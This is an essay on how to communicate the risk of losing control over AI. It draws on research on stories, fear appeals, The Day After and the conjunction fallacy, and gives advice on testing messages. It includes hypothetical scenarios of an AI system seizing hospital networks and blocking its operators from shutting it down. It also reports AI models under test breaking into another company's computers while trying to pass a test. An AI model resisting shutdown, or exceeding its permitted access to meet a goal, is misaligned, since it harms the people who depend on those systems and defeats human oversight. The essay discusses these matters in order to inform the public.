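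A better rewrite keeps the point and replaces whatever is hard to picture. For the strawberry, it might go like this:

"You ask an AI to make a perfect copy of a strawberry, cell by cell. No human knows how, so the AI has to invent the machinery. Now it controls machinery that can build living things, including diseases, and you can't tell by looking at it whether it will make only fruit."

The passage about billions of AI workers also improves if it starts with one of them:

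"An AI that can do an accountant's work can earn an accountant's fee. The fee pays for a computer to run a second copy, which earns its own fee. If the number of copies doubled every month, one would become more than a billion in two and a half years. Because they are copies, they would all share any hidden fault in the first."

Thirty doublings do give slightly more than a billion, but the monthly doubling is an assumption, and the world would run short of chips and of clients who need accountants long before the thirtieth. Leaving out the word "if" would turn the example into an invented forecast. By keeping it and adding a sentence about those limits, a speaker can explain how copying works without claiming to know how fast it would happen.

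### What a story adds

Stories persuade people somewhat more than plain arguments. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared stories with the same kind of message presented as reasons and evidence. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 SD immediately afterwards and 0.16 SD at later follow-ups, on average two months later. Their advantage in changing later behaviour was 0.15 SD. Almost all of the studies were about health, where the recommended action is often something a person can do alone, such as going for a screening. No comparable action lets a person prevent loss of control over AI, so the effect on behaviour may not carry over.

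The advantage appeared in attitudes and intentions but not in beliefs, where it was only 0.02 SD when measured immediately. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on five studies. Still, it gives little reason to expect a story to improve understanding more than a clear explanation would. Metaphors, in the research described earlier, changed beliefs about the facts more than attitudes.

Immersion accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 SD advantage in these studies, though Oschatz and Marker caution that they had too few studies to estimate this well. Stories may persuade for other reasons, such as showing consequences that a list of arguments leaves out.

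Telling people that a story is invented usually doesn't make them less immersed in it, according to Green and Appel. In one experiment they describe, a story about a pupil dropping out of school influenced participants' beliefs about why pupils drop out, even when they had been told beforehand that the case wasn't typical. In other experiments, readers were more likely to adopt general claims from a story than details tied to its setting. Some readers of the story of Sable may therefore come away believing that AI systems can hide their goals, even though they know that the company in it, Galvanic, doesn't exist. Labeling a story as fiction is honest but not enough to prevent false impressions, so the story's general claims have to be defensible.

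### Writing oneself into the future

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application designed to make the story happen to the reader, whereas a fixed story shows what happens to somebody else. The application first asks participants about their circumstances. One AI program uses the answers to write the start of an event in the participant's life, a second predicts how the event would affect them, and a third turns this into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, a fourth program suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

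The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. A randomly chosen third spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Another third read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The rest used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its expert-written story came from a NATO workshop.

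The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine groups scored than the others, in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison | Psychological closeness | Policy support |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science funding, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, compared with the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
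| Satellite security, compared with unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the rows gives a rough estimate of the effect of the experts' stories. Compared with unrelated writing, they raised closeness by about 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites. A communicator without special software could therefore get more than half of the increase from a well-chosen story. The story of the cured girl made science funding feel closer but didn't increase support for it, even though the story had an identifiable child and a happy ending. Readers' support was about 0.06 SD below that of people who had written about celebrities, which is effectively no difference.

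Personalised writing increased closeness by nearly the same amount on both topics, but compared with the experts' stories, it raised support more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over two years as satellites had, and political ideology better predicted people's attitudes to it. In the first experiment, personalised writing raised support by 0.32 SD over the expert's story among people who knew little about the subject, and hardly at all among the rest.

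That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also measured support differently. For science funding, the researchers asked only two questions, one about how much American science had benefited the participant. For satellites they asked seven, including how important the issue was to the participant personally, which nearly repeats the measure of closeness. Wording can't explain everything, since participants also became more favourable to spending on satellite security (0.51 SD) and more willing to oppose politicians who would cut it (0.41 SD). But these are intentions, which the researchers recorded minutes after the writing ended.

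People who felt closer to the risk were also more supportive, and closeness predicted support better than immersion did. But the researchers didn't assign closeness at random, so it may not have caused the support.

In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. Its exactness helped some people picture the delay but led others to reject it. In the second experiment, more than a third of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, including one that the story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A commenter on the study of AI-risk stories raised a similar worry, that making AI takeover scenarios too specific seems to backfire.

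Other participants became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy. Some who wrote about satellites said the story never explained how the attack caused the disruption or what could have prevented it.

### Letters from a child in 2050

Climate researchers tried an even more personal approach, with a disappointing result. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report on the climate in 2050, a letter from an unnamed person living then, or a letter from their own child as an adult. Parents in the last group supplied the child's name, age and location, which an AI worked into the letter. Each parent read about both a good future and a bad one. In the good letter from the child, the child had married under trees planted in the 2030s. In the bad one,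 smog had forced the wedding indoors.

Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by an average of 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Neither detectably changed support for a package of climate policies. The estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and effects larger than a quarter of a point in either direction are unlikely. Parents who read a letter were also three or four percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. That difference could easily be chance, but a real increase of that size would be useful, so the experiment doesn't rule out letters as a way to raise money. A letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

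The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures. If the groups began equal in size, as planned, it includes about 80% of the parents assigned the report but only about 60% of those assigned a letter. The parents who read both letters may have been unusually interested in the subject. That would tend to make the letters look more effective than they were, yet they still showed no clear effect.

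The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding needs replicating. It suggests caution with hopeful endings, such as the one *AI 2027* offers alongside its catastrophe, because a detailed picture of success may remind people how much would have to go right.

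These results are compatible with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues. The letters increased empathy but barely changed how distant climate change felt, so they failed at an earlier stage. Most people also already have firm opinions on climate change, as they do on science funding. Across the two projects, people came to feel for future victims without supporting a policy, or came to feel close to a problem with little change in their support. Closeness and support both rose substantially only on satellites. A campaign that measures only how moved or how personally affected its audience feels can't tell which of these outcomes it has produced.

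### What may carry over to AI

No one has run either experiment on AI risk. Loss of control resembles the satellite attack in one useful way, since both involve computer systems that people depend on but rarely notice. About a third of the positive comments in the satellite experiment were about discovering this dependence, often on card payments. An AI system that disrupted a payment network would affect the same parts of daily life.

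Opinions on AI may be less open to change than opinions on satellite security. AI has been in the news constantly since the summer of 2026, and support for safety standards is already high. Opinions are probably easiest to change on policies that few people have heard of, such as rules on reporting incidents.

Extinction is harder to personalise than a blackout. The participant would live through both of the As-If Machine's scenarios, but a story about one's own life can't continue after everyone has died. It can cover the weeks beforehand, when someone still has decisions to make. Autonomous weapons are hard to personalise for a different reason, because few Americans can realistically imagine meeting one on the way to work. Stories about real victims of mines are a more honest way to make the danger personal than a scene with a drone in a suburban street.

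### One pharmacist and eight billion people

*From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) describes interactive graphics that let users move between the total number of victims and individual people. The designers used them to present human and animal tragedies, and interviews suggested that they could help to educate people. A writer can make the same movement in words. For a future catastrophe there are no real individuals to show, so the person has to be openly imaginary. Here is an attempt with Ruth, the pharmacist from earlier:

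"Ruth, an invented pharmacist in a town of 8,000 people, finds one morning that she can't open any prescriptions. An AI system has taken over the computers that hospitals and pharmacies use, and its operators can't shut it down. Ruth remembers what her regular customers take, but not always the dose. The world has about eight billion people, enough for a million towns like hers, and if all of them are in the same trouble, none can send help. This has not happened, and no AI system has shown that it could do it. But in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Before anyone connects an AI system to a hospital, governments could require proof that its operators can shut it down."

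Most of the details are about ordinary life, so a sceptic has little reason to dispute them. The passage gives no date, death toll or probability, because any figure would be made up and give readers something specific to reject. It mentions a real incident separately from the imagined one, so nobody should think OpenAI's models attacked a hospital. The last sentence connects Ruth's morning to a rule that might have prevented it. Some participants in the satellite experiment found that their own stories lacked this connection.

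The example of Ruth still leaves out why the system took over, which anyone explaining misalignment would have to add. It also doesn't show anybody dying. The reader has to work out how missing medicines lead to billions of deaths, and a writer who believes this would happen should explain the steps instead of hoping the example will make them feel obvious.

Personalising the story further, with the reader's own pharmacy or children, risks getting details wrong. The As-If Machine once suggested a phone call to a participant's aunt, who was dead. Ashkinaze and colleagues also warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented danger feel personal. The safest source of personal details is the audience. A speaker could ask people to write down what they did yesterday that needed a working network, and then what they would have done without one. In the As-If Machine experiments, participants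 accepted only about one in six of the AI's suggestions, and those who accepted more didn't feel any closer to the risk. This is weak evidence that people might get much of the benefit by writing down their own details without AI.

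## Keeping fear and likelihood in proportion

A writer who describes Ruth's morning at the pharmacy wants readers to feel some fear. Fear can make people act or look away, and a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than the evidence justifies. Some readers will also suspect that the warning is an advertisement.

### From fear to action or avoidance

Researchers call a message that frightens people in order to change what they do a fear appeal. The communication scholar Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. It has four steps:

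1. People judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no more attention.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they answer yes to both, they try to reduce the danger by doing what the message recommends. Witte called this danger control.
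4. If they answer no to either, they try to reduce the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it. This is fear control.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, describes the model as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. The model suits a warning about tetanus because the vaccine works and most people can get it. Loss of control over AI is a harder case. Ruth can write to her representative in ten minutes, but she may doubt that her letter will lead to a law, or that the law would restrain a company in another country. According to the model, frightening her more without settling those doubts will make her avoid the subject.

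### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 comparisons, involving 27,372 participants in total, between people who received a frightening message and people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the frightening-message group would be closer to the recommendation than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time.

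Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked only at intentions and behaviour. Across 158 comparisons, they found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. They also separated self-efficacy from response-efficacy information, and the table shows the average effect, in standard deviations, with and without each.

| Reassurance in the message | With it | Without it |
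|---|---:|---:|
| Either kind (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The remedy works (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The audience can carry it out (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Fear appeals had roughly twice the effect when they told people that the remedy works. Telling people that they were capable of carrying it out made no detectable difference, although both are necessary according to the model. The two analyses are not independent, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier list of studies and added only 15 comparisons. The table also compares separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. In a smaller set of 19 comparisons, researchers varied the reassurance within the same experiment, and it added 0.79 SD. That figure is probably too high for most purposes, since some of the messages without reassurance cast doubt on the remedy.

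The results support only a weak form of the model. Messages without reassurance still had a positive effect on average, whereas they should have had no effect or backfired if fear without a remedy led mainly to avoidance. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That is true of the averages, but in a number of the individual experiments people moved away from the recommendation. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05 SD), though with only 21 comparisons the true difference could be as large as 0.3 SD either way. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several predictions about messages that mention death, and none held. Those predictions came from the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues use to explain why people avoid talk of extinction.

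Behaviour is harder to change than these averages suggest. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 results with a 2013 meta-analysis in which threat had an effect only when efficacy was high, as Witte's model predicts. The 2013 analysis covered only six studies, but they measured behaviour, while most of the evidence in the larger analyses is about what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, a frightening flipchart did not lead more people to get a tetanus vaccine.

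Most of this research, like the research on stories, is about health. Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because nobody can prevent either danger alone. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06 SD. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the figure for environmental and social topics at 0.24, but with so few studies it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.45. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), a study of how people respond to pictures and icons of climate change, found that frightening images attract attention well but that fear is generally ineffective at getting people personally engaged. So a campaigner can't judge whether a poster of a burning city engages people by counting how many stop to look at it.

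### What *The Day After* changed

The closest precedent for a film about an AI catastrophe is *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It follows farmers, doctors and airmen in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone, and volunteers staffed telephone hotlines for distressed viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

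*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that over 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Researchers surveyed random samples of the population by telephone before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change much. The researchers also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, though many people had expected the film to damage his arms policy.

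One possible reason is that the film shows what a nuclear war would do but not how to prevent one. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons had organised viewing parties to promote their own answer. But right after the film, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had rested on this for decades. Viewers could conclude from the film either that the country had too many missiles or that it needed a strong deterrent.

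Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was now more on people's minds, and they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched. But they were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. Of these changes, the lower expectation of survival is the closest to a gain in knowledge.

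Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, so non-viewers aren't a clean comparison group. The results also fit Witte's model poorly, because intentions to act rose while people's sense of efficacy fell. Perhaps people who felt less able to help still said they would act, and then did little. That would fit the absence of a new movement, but the survey didn't measure what they did afterward.

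James Steyaert had predicted that the film would make people less willing to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear remedy. For *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), Steyaert gave questionnaires to 63 students before and after they watched it, and to 316 who hadn't seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers think about the subject without seeing the film's images. The evidence is weak because there were so few viewers, all of them students.

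Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's survey to show that the film made nuclear war more salient and mobilised the public. The survey supports the first claim, but its only evidence for the second is that people said they intended to act. The size of the audience does not show that fear was growing. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, found that expectations of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

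The film's effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the other 80 million viewers. He saw it before the broadcast and later wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Since several events came close together, nobody can measure the film's share. Reagan found the film convincing but did not adopt the remedy that antinuclear campaigners wanted. In the short run, he continued to place new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence.

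### Whether Hiroshima made nuclear war easier to picture

Trippenbach and colleagues think the memory of bombed cities gave *The Day After* an advantage over any film about AI. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and older surveys give some reason for doubt.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies dating back to 1945. Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. Americans asked to imagine a nuclear war talked more about material destruction, and their descriptions had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. "We'll just all be blown up," one said. Their descriptions in 1982 were much like those from 1954, when memories of the Second World War were far fresher. This suggests that those memories had not made nuclear war easy to picture.

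Knowing that Hiroshima had burned evidently did not lead most Americans to picture the people in it. The surveys don't rule out that the bombing made some difference. Without it, people might have found nuclear war even harder to imagine, and nobody asked them to describe an AI takeover for comparison. A film could show the people in a catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe had a precedent.

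Fiske's respondents also resemble the voters who now expect AI to cause extinction but rank other issues higher. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet most people seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it beyond telling pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze. Nuclear war had a terrible precedent, but Fiske notes that people still had little sense that their actions would have any effect.

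### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate. But relations are suspended in every case where both events happen, so the longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one.

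Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. Stories about AI can mislead people in the same way. "An AI system cuts off a country's medicines" sounds far-fetched to many people. The claim seems more believable once a writer adds a company in a hurry, a hidden fault and a failed shutdown, although each addition is one more thing that has to happen.

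Here is how the chances shrink in a longer version of the story about Ruth. All the figures are invented. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---:|
| Hospitals and pharmacies come to depend on one AI system | 80% |
| Training has left the system with a goal that nobody intended | 64% |
| The company's tests miss it | 51% |
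| The system stops its operators from shutting it down | 41% |
| The backup computers fail too | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328. The whole story is therefore about twice as likely not to happen as to happen, though a reader who finds every step probable may feel that the whole story is probable too. The 80% figure is also generous, since many experts would put the second and fourth steps much lower.

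Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic. If they split each step in two and give all ten steps an 80% chance, the total falls to 11%, but describing a step in more detail doesn't make it less likely. Each half would need a chance of about 89% to leave the total unchanged. They can also forget that the steps are linked. A company that depends on its system for income may test it less carefully, so the third step may be more likely once the first has happened.

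### One route among many

The calculation gives the chance of one particular story, but people who worry about AI rarely claim that one story will come true; they reply that a catastrophe could happen in many ways. Suppose, again using invented figures, that there are ten ways, each with a 3% chance, and that none affects the chance of the others. The chance of avoiding any one of them is 97%, so the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe, although each story alone is very unlikely.

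The reply correctly explains why a critic who refutes one scenario has not shown that AI is safe, but it assumes that the routes are independent. All ten might require an AI system that can outwit its operators. Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone ever builds such a system, and each route has a 10% chance if they do. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 20%. If all ten always happened together or not at all, that chance would be only 3%. Inventing more routes is also as easy as inventing more details, and a long list can frighten people without containing any evidence.

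A storyteller can use both calculations without presenting any numbers to the audience. The narrator could begin by saying, "This is one way it might happen. The details will almost certainly be wrong." Because this caveat comes first, it can't look like a retreat from an objection, as it might with the story of Sable. It would also help readers of *AI 2027* to separate the general danger from the specific dates. Someone with enough time could tell two short stories with different causes, so that the audience doesn't take either as the forecast.

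### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can be sincere but help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it. OpenAI and Anthropic were then considering selling shares to the public, and investors might well conclude that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

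The usual answer is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up a job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Academics with no AI product signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, though so did the heads of the leading companies. Giving up an income is good evidence that people mean what they say, but neither that sacrifice nor a company's financial interest shows whether a warning is correct. Fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of it.

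Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that people in the industry now seem to believe it. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best. An employee who resigns may still believe the myth, so having nothing to sell doesn't make them independent. Ball's argument is a reason to ask insiders for evidence and to consult people outside the industry. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, since a group can reach a correct conclusion for bad reasons.

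There is little evidence on whom the public believes. A quarter of the respondents in Politico's September poll regarded extinction warnings from AI leaders as marketing, and conservatives in Engagious' dial tests found the executives' warnings unconvincing. One of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, which tried to persuade women to check for a disease, varied the credibility of the source. The fear appeal had an effect of 0.25 SD from a more credible source and 0.06 SD from a less credible one. With 134 women in each comparison, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A direct test for AI would attribute the same warning to an executive, a former employee or an academic, and compare how many people believed it.

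Until someone provides better evidence, communicators can at least say what interest the speaker has in the claim. For example, "OpenAI, which sells AI models, says its own models broke into another company's computers" lets listeners decide how much to discount the claim. Beginning with something that people outside the company can confirm also helps.

### Stating uncertainty beside a striking image

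Many people will see only the picture and the few words next to it. If the uncertainty appears in the eighth paragraph, those people will never learn of it. Suppose a campaign has made a picture of a city at night with every light out. The caption could read:

"This scene is imaginary. An AI system has shut down the power grid, and its operators can't regain control. No AI system has done this, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases. Some AI researchers think a disaster this bad, or worse, could happen within ten years. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people would catch the problem in time."

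The caption explains why experts disagree. "Experts disagree" alone could mean anything from small differences in probability estimates to a rejection of the whole idea. The caption doesn't say how many researchers hold each view, though, so a reader might assume an even split. A writer who has a good survey of researchers should give the range of answers.

Numbers need more care than words because they look like measurements. According to Ball, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated in September that the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade was greater than 10%. A headline writer could easily shorten this to "Experts: 10% chance of extinction", which turns one person's judgement into a consensus and drops the time frame. A fair version includes who made the estimate, what outcome it covers and by when. It also makes clear that the figure is a judgement, unlike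 a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain, which is based on thousands of similar days. A writer who quotes one high estimate can reasonably add the view of someone who thinks the chance is far lower, and their reasons.

Speakers should also separate how bad a catastrophe would be from how likely it is. A picture of a dark city can help show that a catastrophe would be terrible, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. A speaker who thinks that even a 1% chance of extinction justifies strict rules can say so without making the chance sound like 50%.

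### Naming a remedy without promising that it works

The passage about Ruth's pharmacy ended by proposing that governments require proof that operators can shut an AI system down. A campaigner who has read the research on efficacy might be tempted to add, "This rule will keep us safe." Nobody knows that, and one failure after the rule took effect would discredit whoever had promised it. A more careful version might be:

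"Before a company connects an AI system to a hospital or a power grid, the law could make it prove to outside inspectors that its staff can shut the system down. That wouldn't prevent every failure, and a system might behave differently in a test than in real use. But inspectors could find some dangerous faults before anyone's life depended on the system. You can write to your representative today and ask whether they would vote for this."

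The third sentence explains how the remedy would reduce the danger, the kind of reassurance that made a difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. The second sentence states the remedy's limits, which may reduce support somewhat but probably won't turn people against the message. Even fear appeals that presented the remedy as ineffective had an average effect of 0.23 SD, no worse than those that didn't mention whether it worked. That figure comes from only 17 comparisons, mostly about health, and none tested this wording. The last sentence recommends writing just one letter because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended doing something once (0.43 SD) instead of repeatedly (0.21).

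Talk of inevitability can undermine all this. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Kendall-Taylor (2026) criticises American senators who want to regulate AI but describe Congress as a glacier beside a rushing stream. Kendall-Taylor, who heads the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how Americans think about social issues, argues that such language makes the companies seem untouchable and regulation seem pointless. The institute advises explaining that people make AI products and that lawmakers have real power over them. The article gives no figures on how much difference this makes, but the advice fits the research on efficacy.

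Anyone explaining loss of control has to adapt that advice, because the danger is that people might lose their power over AI. Saying "Humans are in charge" would contradict the rest of the film. But companies and governments still decide whether to build a more capable system and what to connect it to, and a narrator can say so without promising that they could take control back later.

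## Testing whether the material works

Research on fear, remedies and wording can't establish in advance whether a particular film or picture about AI will work, so communicators still have to test it. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or add a picture. Two versions of a message typically differed in persuasiveness by about 0.2 standard deviations. For 28 of the 30 choices, the version that did better on average could plausibly do worse in a new study. Adding a picture to a text had an average effect of 0.11 SD, but the effect in a new study could plausibly range from −0.5 to 0.7.

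Professional judgement is not much help either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict the effects of 172 political messages. Staff of campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups did no better than members of the public, and both groups barely beat chance.

### Asking a few people to retell it

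The easiest test is to show the material to about eight people who had no part in making it, take it away, and ask them to explain it as they would to a friend. The tester writes down their words and notes every misreading. Suppose the material is a picture of the farmer whose irrigation pipe matched a drone's target profile. If two people say that the pilot mistook the pipe for a gun, the caption did not make clear that there was no pilot. The makers can then rewrite the caption and test the material on eight new people.

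Testing a picture on eight people is enough to reveal most of the common misreadings, but not to show how common each one is. If 30% of the public would misread the picture, the chance that at least one of the eight will is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

It is best to run these tests in person or by phone, because people online may answer with a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nearly a third of workers report using language models for text-heavy online tasks. A chatbot's neat summary of the caption would hide the confusion the tester is looking for.

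### Choosing an outcome and a comparison

A film's makers should write down which outcome would count as success before they collect survey data. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes and the film affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance, and makers who choose their outcome afterwards will probably choose that one.

The outcome that matters is often behaviour, which is hard to observe. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of two messages was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Asking people what they intend to do is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two posters, but a poor way to predict how many will write to their representative, because many people who intend to write never do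 so.

The right comparison depends on the decision the makers face. Comparing people who watch a film with people who don't shows whether the film is better than nothing, and comparing the film with a plain text of the same facts shows whether the images add anything. An editor who has two pictures and room for one needs to compare the pictures with each other.

Comparing a message with no message can give a very different result from comparing it with a standard one. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, four messages each made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did. None of the four consistently did better than a standard public health message. One seemed to do better at first, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later.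 A campaign that compares an expensive film only with no message could miss that a leaflet would have worked as well.

An unrelated film is a fairer baseline than no message, because both groups then spend five minutes watching something. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with a similar comparison, in which a chatbot either challenged participants' belief in a conspiracy theory or talked with them about something else.

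### How many people to recruit

A computer should then assign people to the groups at random. The number needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, a good approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold, which means that if the material has no effect, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the effect really is of size d, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For 0.2 SD the formula gives 15.68 / 0.04 = 392. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples the number to 1,568. The table uses the slightly more exact figures in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, from a research unit in Cambridge.

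| Effect to detect | People per group | Both groups | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 350 | $550 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 786 | $1,200 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 3,136 | $4,900 |

The costs are based on what Wilson paid in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which was $125.71 for 80 people to each read a text for about three minutes. Longer material costs more to test. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 a person for a task they expected to take an hour, and at that rate the test in the middle row would cost about $13,000.

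Many researchers recruit too few people. The median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection had 161 participants, which gives it only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 80 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.31 SD to be statistically significant, so a study that correctly detects an effect of 0.2 SD will overstate it by at least half.

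Some survey responses may come from chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on most survey platforms, but estimated that chatbots had completed 16% of the responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that other researchers have overstated the threat, though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. If 16% of the responses came from chatbots that the film could not affect, an effect of 0.2 SD would shrink to about 0.17, and the tester would need about 560 responses per group instead of 393.

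### Questions that measure understanding

Someone can become more worried about a danger while misunderstanding it, so the survey needs questions with right and wrong answers. The table gives examples for the picture of the farmer and for the 150-word account of the Hugging Face break-in. The multiple-choice options would include the misreadings.

| Material | Question | Right answer | Misreading to look for |
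|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and farmer | What chose the farmer as a target? | Software that matched the pipe to its target profile | A pilot watching a screen |
| Drone and farmer | Would better sensors have saved the farmer? | No, they detected the pipe correctly | Yes, the drone malfunctioned |
| Drone and farmer | Did the drone disobey the people who switched it on? | No | Yes, it turned against them |
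| Hugging Face | Who told the models to attack that company? | Nobody | OpenAI, or criminals |
| Hugging Face | What were the models trying to do? | Pass a test | Escape, or harm people |
| Hugging Face | What does the break-in show about extinction? | Neither that AI could cause it nor that it couldn't | That AI will cause it, or that it can't |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, people who guess will be right a quarter of the time. If 40% of people answer correctly, perhaps only 20% knew the answer and the other 20% guessed it, since a quarter of the 80% who didn't know would guess right.

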